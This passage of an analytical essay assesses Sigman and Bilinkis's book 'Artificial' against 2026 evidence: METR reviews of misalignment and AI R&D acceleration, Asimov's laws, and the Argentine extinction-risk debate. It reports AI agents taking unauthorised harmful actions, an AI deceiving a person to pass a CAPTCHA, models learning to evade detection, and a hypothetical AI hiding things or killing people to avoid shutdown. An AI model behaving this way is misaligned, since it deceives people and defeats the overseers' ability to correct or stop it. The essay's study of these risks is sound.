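METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that case in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because alignment training or safeguards had worked. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing from it. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the present margin of safety will shrink as the models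 improve, much as the book's metaphor of childhood implies.

Better measurement would help, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there is no settled method for finding out whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. AI agents also took unauthorised, harmful actions in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

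This shows that nobody can yet promise that machines will keep following their directives, not that machines will abandon them. Sigman and Bilinkis write only that machines, while young, will "perhaps" follow our directives.

### Machines that improve themselves

For Sigman and Bilinkis, the critical point would come when an intelligence could redesign its own neural structure, optimise its training methods and improve its code, which would be full recursive self-improvement. In late 2026 the process is only partial. AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors, while people direct it.

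How far such a loop can go depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder. Suppose a new generation of AI takes twelve months to develop and each generation doubles the speed of research. If improvements get no harder to find, the next generation takes six months and the one after takes three, so any number of generations would take less than 24 months in total. If each improvement takes twice as much work as the last, the extra work cancels out the extra speed and every generation still takes a year. Real progress could fall between these cases or be slower than both, and physical limits such as the supply of chips would constrain it.

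METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts.

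METR measured the pace with Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, so one year brought about as much progress as two years had earlier. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI accounted for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without its help the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

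These numbers are less reliable than they look. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

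The acceleration is also not the same as a machine redesigning itself. According to a list of criticisms reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. If those tasks used to take 26% of everyone's time and Claude now did them instantly, the other 74% would take as long as before, and development would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Much of any doubling must therefore come from work that people still lead. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but it calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity.

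The strongest reason to doubt that the loop will run away is that people could remain the bottleneck. Somebody still has to choose which questions to pursue and judge the results, and experiments need computers that take time to build. But METR looked for bottlenecks and found none that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic removed that analysis too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is close to fully automated by the end of that year. Extrapolating a steep trend is an unreliable way to forecast, especially when the last tasks to automate may be the hardest.

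In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The book's premise about self-improvement, which was speculation about a distant machine in 2023, by 2026 described the direction in which at least one large company was moving.

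The conclusion could be true even if AI never improves itself, because human researchers, working at their own pace, could still build a machine more intelligent than we are. Self-improvement matters because it would leave us less time to discover that a machine had learned the wrong aims, or that people had given it too much power.

### War, nuclear weapons and Asimov's laws

People could use machines against each other long before machines could set the rules. In Miranda Baires's summary, the book warns that geopolitical and economic tensions may favour destructive uses of AI, with each side in a human conflict backed by its own machines. If artificial general intelligence arrives later, the conflict could become one between people and machines.

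Sigman and Bilinkis compare AI with nuclear weapons. The Second World War sped up the development of both, but afterwards AI became an academic curiosity, while nuclear arsenals became the key to the balance of power for eight decades. They add that the first embryonic AI project arose from the urgent need to save humanity from its own power to destroy itself.

Eight decades without a nuclear war give limited reason for hope about AI. Only a few states have nuclear weapons, enrichment plants are hard to hide, and each side knows roughly how the other could retaliate. A trained neural network, by contrast, is a file that a thief can copy, and the same model may help a business write letters and an army choose targets. The comparison holds better for hardware, because training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which governments can try to count and control.

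Deterrence also left time for a person to question a machine's warning. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If two armies let AI respond within seconds, neither can risk waiting for a person to check the warning. Military rivalry is therefore another way people might give machines power without intending to, even if the machines don't want anything.

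The book also cites the three laws of robotics from novelist Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround". A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the other two. Miranda Baires adds that nobody can guarantee a superhuman intelligence would respect these laws.

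Asimov knew that getting a machine to obey the laws is only part of the difficulty. In "Runaround", a robot on Mercury is casually ordered to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. Its makers have strengthened its instinct for self-preservation, so it circles the pool at the distance where the second and third laws balance. The laws also don't specify who decides what counts as harm. In a later story, "The Evitable Conflict", the machines that manage the world economy conclude that the first law requires them to protect humanity as a whole. To obey it, they quietly take charge of humanity's future and set the rules.

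A more basic obstacle is that engineers can't write a law into a neural network and know that it will hold. They can train a model on text about the law and reward behaviour that seems to follow it, but that raises the CoinRun problem again. A government that wants autonomous weapons would not want the first law in them anyway.

### Sigman's interview of October 2023

Sigman sounded much calmer in person. When Martínez Ron suggested to him that our days as the most intelligent species seem to be numbered, Sigman replied, "We know it will happen", but said that doesn't mean it will happen soon.

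He thought AI differs from earlier technologies. A pencil doesn't decide to write and a bomb doesn't decide to go off, but an AI makes its own decisions within its programming, which gives it something that people recognise as a sense of agency. But he rejected treating AI as a god, and said it is up to people to decide whether its decisions have any value. He compared it to a jungle, dangerous but fascinating and full of life, and recommended less fear and less reverence. He said people should treat it as a tool or a muse, not as an adversary.

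Martínez Ron then raised the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning that AI could endanger democracy and has "hacked" language, the operating system of human society. Sigman agreed that this could happen, but said that history is full of such hacking and of tragedies, and that people don't need AI to destroy their own principles and values. He added that AI is a very powerful tool for manipulation when somebody uses it against other people.

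The last danger they discussed was deception. Martínez Ron brought up a case in which an AI got past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out, by persuading a person that it was blind. Sigman answered that AI is like children, who learn very well how to deceive and have to break some rules before they learn the consequences. He said that machines and children both have to understand exceptions and nuances, not just apply rules literally.

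Most of this is compatible with the book. Chapter 11 gives no date for the change either, so Sigman can consistently believe that it will come and that it is far off. The remark about people destroying their own values is true, but it doesn't answer the argument, because human wars and tyrannies have always left other humans in charge, while the book concludes that no human would be.

The comparison with children is harder to reconcile. In the book, machines may still obey during their childhood and become dangerous as they grow up, whereas in the interview they deceive as children and growing up is the cure. A child learns the consequences of lying over many years, among stronger people who often catch the lie and whose affection the child needs. Engineers can penalise a model when they catch it deceiving them, but this may teach it either to be honest or to avoid being caught, and avoiding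 being caught becomes easier to learn as the model gets more capable. Sigman's advice to treat AI as a tool or a muse makes good sense for the chatbots of 2023, which had little power, but it doesn't help with the machines of chapter 11, which are no longer tools because they set the rules.

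## How the book was received and what its authors have said since

Penguin Random House calls Sigman a *neurocientífico superventas*, a bestselling neuroscientist, in its description of *Artificial*. He earned that label with an earlier book, *El poder de las palabras* ("The Power of Words"). On 4 November 2022, the earlier book was seventh on the non-fiction list in the Spanish newspaper El Mundo (2022), down from fourth the week before, in its fifth week on the list.

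### How many people have read it

*De Isabel Allende a Jorge Fernández Díaz*, a March 2024 La Nación article on what makes a bestseller in Argentina, reports sales of more than 200,000 copies for that earlier book. Penguin Random House had cited the book to the newspaper as a recent bestseller. The article doesn't mention *Artificial*, which had been out for about five months. The omission is only weak evidence that *Artificial* sold poorly, since a publisher that needs an example will usually name one of its biggest successes.

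The publisher Trini Vergara told La Nación that 10,000 copies are now enough to make a book a bestseller in Argentina, whereas a bestseller in the 1970s or 1980s might sell 30,000 and sometimes 100,000. Vergara considers a printing of 3,000 a big bet, and 5,000 makes sense only for a book that the publisher expects to be a bestseller. *Artificial* could therefore have sold a twentieth as many copies as *El poder de las palabras* and still have been a bestseller.

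It is unclear how well the book sold. Neither the publisher nor the press seems to have released a sales figure or print run, and there is no obvious dated bestseller list from Argentina, Spain, Mexico or Colombia that includes it.

The book's editions are a better clue to its sales. Debate published it in both Barcelona and Bogotá in 2023, and the American edition followed. An online bookseller has since listed a 2026 edition for pre-order at €12.30, well below the €18.90 that *El poder de las palabras* cost in 2022. Publishers don't often bring out a cheaper edition of a book that failed, so *Artificial* has probably sold at least respectably, and it may have sold much better.

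### Two academic reviews

In a review, Miranda Baires of the Central American University in El Salvador calls the book an excellent introduction and recommends it to readers new to the subject. Baires praises the clear explanations, which keep the technical terms from confusing a general reader, and the range of fields that Sigman and Bilinkis draw on, from economics to literature. Baires also describes the book as only one of a great many publications.

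Miranda Baires disputes almost nothing in the book. The remark about biases in the value function is the closest the review comes to an objection. To support the book's warnings about leashes and cages, the review cites two texts from 2023: an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, and an essay in *Time* by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The letter called for a pause in large AI experiments, and Yudkowsky replied that a pause was not enough and all such work should stop. Miranda Baires doesn't say which of these positions the book supports, or whether either is right.

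The review also repeats the book's point about training dates, although that point mattered much less by 2025, when the review appeared. The review doesn't help readers tell which parts of the 2023 book had become outdated.

A communication scholar at the Pontifical Catholic University of Peru reviewed the book even more warmly for a Spanish journal in the second half of 2026. The reviewer calls it necessary reading, likes its humanistic approach, and recommends it to teachers and students of communication and journalism. The reviewer quotes the passage about the most intelligent species setting the rules and finds it the most disturbing part of the book, but then turns to IBM's definition of AI without asking whether the passage is true. Much of the rest of the review is about AI-generated images and the risk of false information, which matter more to journalists than the book's argument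 does.

This second reviewer also counts Bilinkis among Singularity University's renowned scientists, misreading the word "alongside" in the author notes.

Both reviewers recommend the book to colleagues and students, but neither names a course that has adopted it, so their reviews aren't evidence that it has been used in teaching.

### Festivals and press

In 2025, Sigman took the book to two events in Colombia run by the Hay Festival, a literary festival. Hay Festival's *Mariano Sigman in conversation with the José Carlos Cueto* (2025) announces the event in Cartagena, and Hay Festival's *Mariano Sigman in conversation with Claudia Aponte* (2025) announces the one in Medellín. Both describe a discussion of benefits as well as challenges, and both call *Artificial* his new book, although it came out in 2023. The invitations show that the organisers expected an audience for Sigman, who was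 already well known, but it's hard to say how much of that audience came for the book.

In Spain, Martínez Ron introduced the 2023 interview in elDiario.es by describing the book as far from both apocalyptic messages and uncritical optimism. In his summary, AI is a tool that people can benefit from or turn into a weapon, and the authors are more interested in its use as a virtual trainer or a complementary mind. A Brazilian university institute published the interview in Portuguese within five days. Martínez Ron's description was fair to most of the book, but three years later one of its two authors was best known in the Argentine press for warning that AI might end in catastrophe.

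### Bilinkis in the Argentine debate of 2026

The debate began when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the American company Anthropic and before that at OpenAI, resigned and wrote on social media that AI companies were gambling with the survival of our species. Muro (2026) recounts this in *¿Todos vamos a morir en manos de la IA?*, a newsletter on the Argentine site Cenital. In an interview, Coxon said that colleagues feared human extinction before the end of the decade. Coxon warned that a future system much more intelligent than any person might wipe people out to avoid being switched off. By mid-September the statement had more than 150 million views.

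Argentine newspapers sought out local experts. On 10 September, Lanzi (2026), in *¿Existe más de un 10% de probabilidad de que una IA termine*, asked specialists about a 10% chance of extinction, and they also pointed to what they saw as the real challenges of the present. Three days later, the Rosario newspaper El Ciudadano ran *Alguien debería frenar esto* (2026), an article from the site Data Clave. It opened with a warning from Bilinkis that if AI becomes more intelligent than us, "it will deceive us easily".

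Bilinkis's warning is incomplete, because deceiving someone takes both an understanding of what they believe and a reason to mislead them, and greater intelligence supplies only the understanding. Adults could easily fool a four-year-old, but mostly don't. A machine's reason to deceive would have to come from its goals. Coxon's scenario includes such a reason, since a machine pursuing a task has a motive to hide anything that would get it switched off. With that premise added, the warning is reasonable.

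He made the case to a younger audience on Luzu, an Argentine streaming channel. Gallardo reports in *¿Cómo la IA podría matarnos a todos?* that he explained the most dangerous side of AI there. The article's other theme is that looking at chatbots is no longer enough to understand how far the technology has moved. This is an important change from 2023, when the book could devote long passages to prompts. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, may have acted before anybody reads what it did.

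Bilinkis was just as pessimistic in October. He called AI the greatest technological change in history and argued that it speeds up change and makes the future harder to anticipate (Fleiderman, 2026, *Bilinkis sobre la IA*). A week later, the Colombian news site Pulzo reported him as saying that he would not want to be in our children's place and could not imagine what the world will be like in two years (Aponte, 2026, *No quisiera estar en el lugar de nuestros hijos*).

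The claim that nobody can picture 2028 is compatible with the claim that machines will end up in charge. Someone playing against Stockfish can't predict its next move, because that would require playing as well as it does, but can predict that it will win. The comparison only works if people and machines are opponents, though, and that part of the argument needs the most defending.

On 27 November, on a podcast reported by Infobae, Bilinkis told Hadad that it is ridiculous to think we are going to set the rules "if we create a species or creature more intelligent than us". Chapter 11 of the book uses the same Spanish phrase for setting the rules, *fijar las reglas*, and also the word "species".

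The small differences matter more than the similarity. In the book, readers can do little except wait for machines to overtake them. In November the claim starts with "if we create", which makes the outcome depend on a decision people have not yet made. The wording about the rules is also weaker, since the book says machines will set them, while the podcast version says only that we will not. Bilinkis sounded more alarmed in 2026 than the book did, but his claim was easier to defend.

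It is also consistent with the rest of what Bilinkis told Hadad, which was that society still has time to debate limits on AI, stop harmful uses and steer its development. He called for regulation. If a superior machine would ignore our rules, those limits have to come before anybody builds one. Rules against the other dangers he discussed, which were disinformation, computer attacks and social manipulation, would not stop anyone from building one, because they restrain people who misuse AI. A country could enforce all of them perfectly and still have a company within its borders building the machine he fears. Bilinkis has a stronger case for regulation than the book made, but it combines two arguments, and a law that addressed one danger might do nothing about the other.

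He discussed power in human hands in another interview, with a news site in Mendoza. In *La inteligencia artificial será una de las principales palancas de presión*, Martínez quotes him calling AI one of the main levers of pressure in future geopolitical disputes. This fits the book's warning about rival countries backed by their own machines. It also points to an obstacle to the limits he wants, since a government that sees AI as a lever will not want to be the first to give it up.

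### Whether the two authors now differ

Sigman seems to have stayed out of this debate. He has made no obvious public statement about AI in 2026, and the announcements of his 2025 festival events give only their themes. The latest detailed account of his views is still the October 2023 interview, in which he advised less fear and less reverence.

Sigman and Bilinkis have made remarks about deception that are hard to reconcile. Sigman thought in 2023 that machines could grow out of it, as children do, while Bilinkis said in 2026 that more intelligence makes it easier. But AI went from answering questions to carrying out work between those remarks, and Bilinkis's own remarks were milder in 2023, when he compared AI to cars and bicycles.

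Bilinkis and Sigman would disagree only if Sigman had looked at the same developments and remained calm, and nobody seems to have asked him about them in public. Chapter 11, which both men signed, was already gloomier than the interviews promoting the book. Bilinkis has probably moved closer to the view at the end of the book, while Sigman's current opinion is unknown.

### Two objections from Argentina

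Muro distrusts the whole conversation. He writes that anyone who warns that these companies could destroy humanity also promotes what the companies can do, and that nobody then questions their technological power or what investors expect of them.

Muro is right about the incentive, but a warning can be good advertising and also true. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% chance of catastrophe, the number in La Nación's headline. If people at AI companies would give such warnings equally often whether or not the danger was real, the reader should stay at 10%. If they would give them one and a half times as often when it was real, the reader should move to about 14%. Muro's argument is a good reason to raise the estimate only slightly, but it doesn't justify lowering it below 10%.

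A resignation also counts for more than a press release because the person who resigns gives up a job, though they may keep their shares. There is also evidence of worry beyond what companies choose to publicise. On 30 August Nicolás Martorell, who studies how AI systems work internally at the University of Buenos Aires, told De Ambrosio (2026), in *Hay mucho pesimismo en la misma comunidad que hace las IA*, that there is a great deal of pessimism in the community that makes them. His description doesn't depend on Coxon's.

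Muro's complaint about unquestioned power is harder to dismiss, because most people in the debate can't check what the companies' systems can do. METR's study of Anthropic is the kind of outside check that would help, but even that relied on the company's own data. Bilinkis deserves a milder version of the same suspicion, since anyone with a book about AI gains when the public thinks AI is enormously important.

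The other objection came from Alexander Ditzend, founder and president of the Argentine Society of Artificial Intelligence, who told Menghini (2026), in *No hay evidencia*, that there is no evidence that AI is a danger to humanity. Ditzend thinks AI has gigantic potential to change our lives and that people should adopt it with *conciencia*, which means both awareness and conscience.

This claim has respectable support if it is limited to the systems of 2026. METR also judged the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models to be low that summer. People who predict extinction should give the public more than a frightening story, and "no evidence" is a fair reply to anyone who offers only that.

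Bilinkis and Coxon are talking about machines that don't exist yet, so the evidence has to be indirect. It includes the CoinRun program that skilfully pursued the wrong goal, the AI agents that took harmful actions without permission in 2026, and METR's view that the risk was low more because of the models' limits than because of their training. This evidence doesn't prove that a superior machine would turn on people, but it gives Ditzend's side something specific to answer. The case for alarm would be much weaker if developers could reliably predict how a model will behave in situations unlike its training, and their predictions stayed accurate as models improved.

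### Opinion and policy

Bilinkis appears regularly in the Argentine media and has had some coverage in Colombia. But he was already on the radio and in the newspapers before *Artificial*, so this coverage can't be credited to the book, and people who hear him on a podcast may not have read it.

An effect on public opinion or government policy is harder still to find. Perfil's *Inteligencia artificial* (2026), an opinion article of 15 September, warns against both demonising and idealising AI and argues for limits that do not hold back innovation. Bilinkis could agree with much of that, but so could nearly everybody who took part in the debate, and it was Coxon's resignation that had put the subject on the front pages. Showing that the book or its authors had changed minds would require surveys from before and after, or a legislator who cited them.

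El Ciudadano contrasted Bilinkis's warning, and Pope Leo XIV's call to "disarm" AI, with President Javier Milei's decision to lift every restriction so that the technology could establish itself in Argentina. The article is openly hostile to Milei, and "every restriction" may be an exaggeration. Still, when Bilinkis asked for limits in November, he was asking a government that had offered the industry freedom from them.
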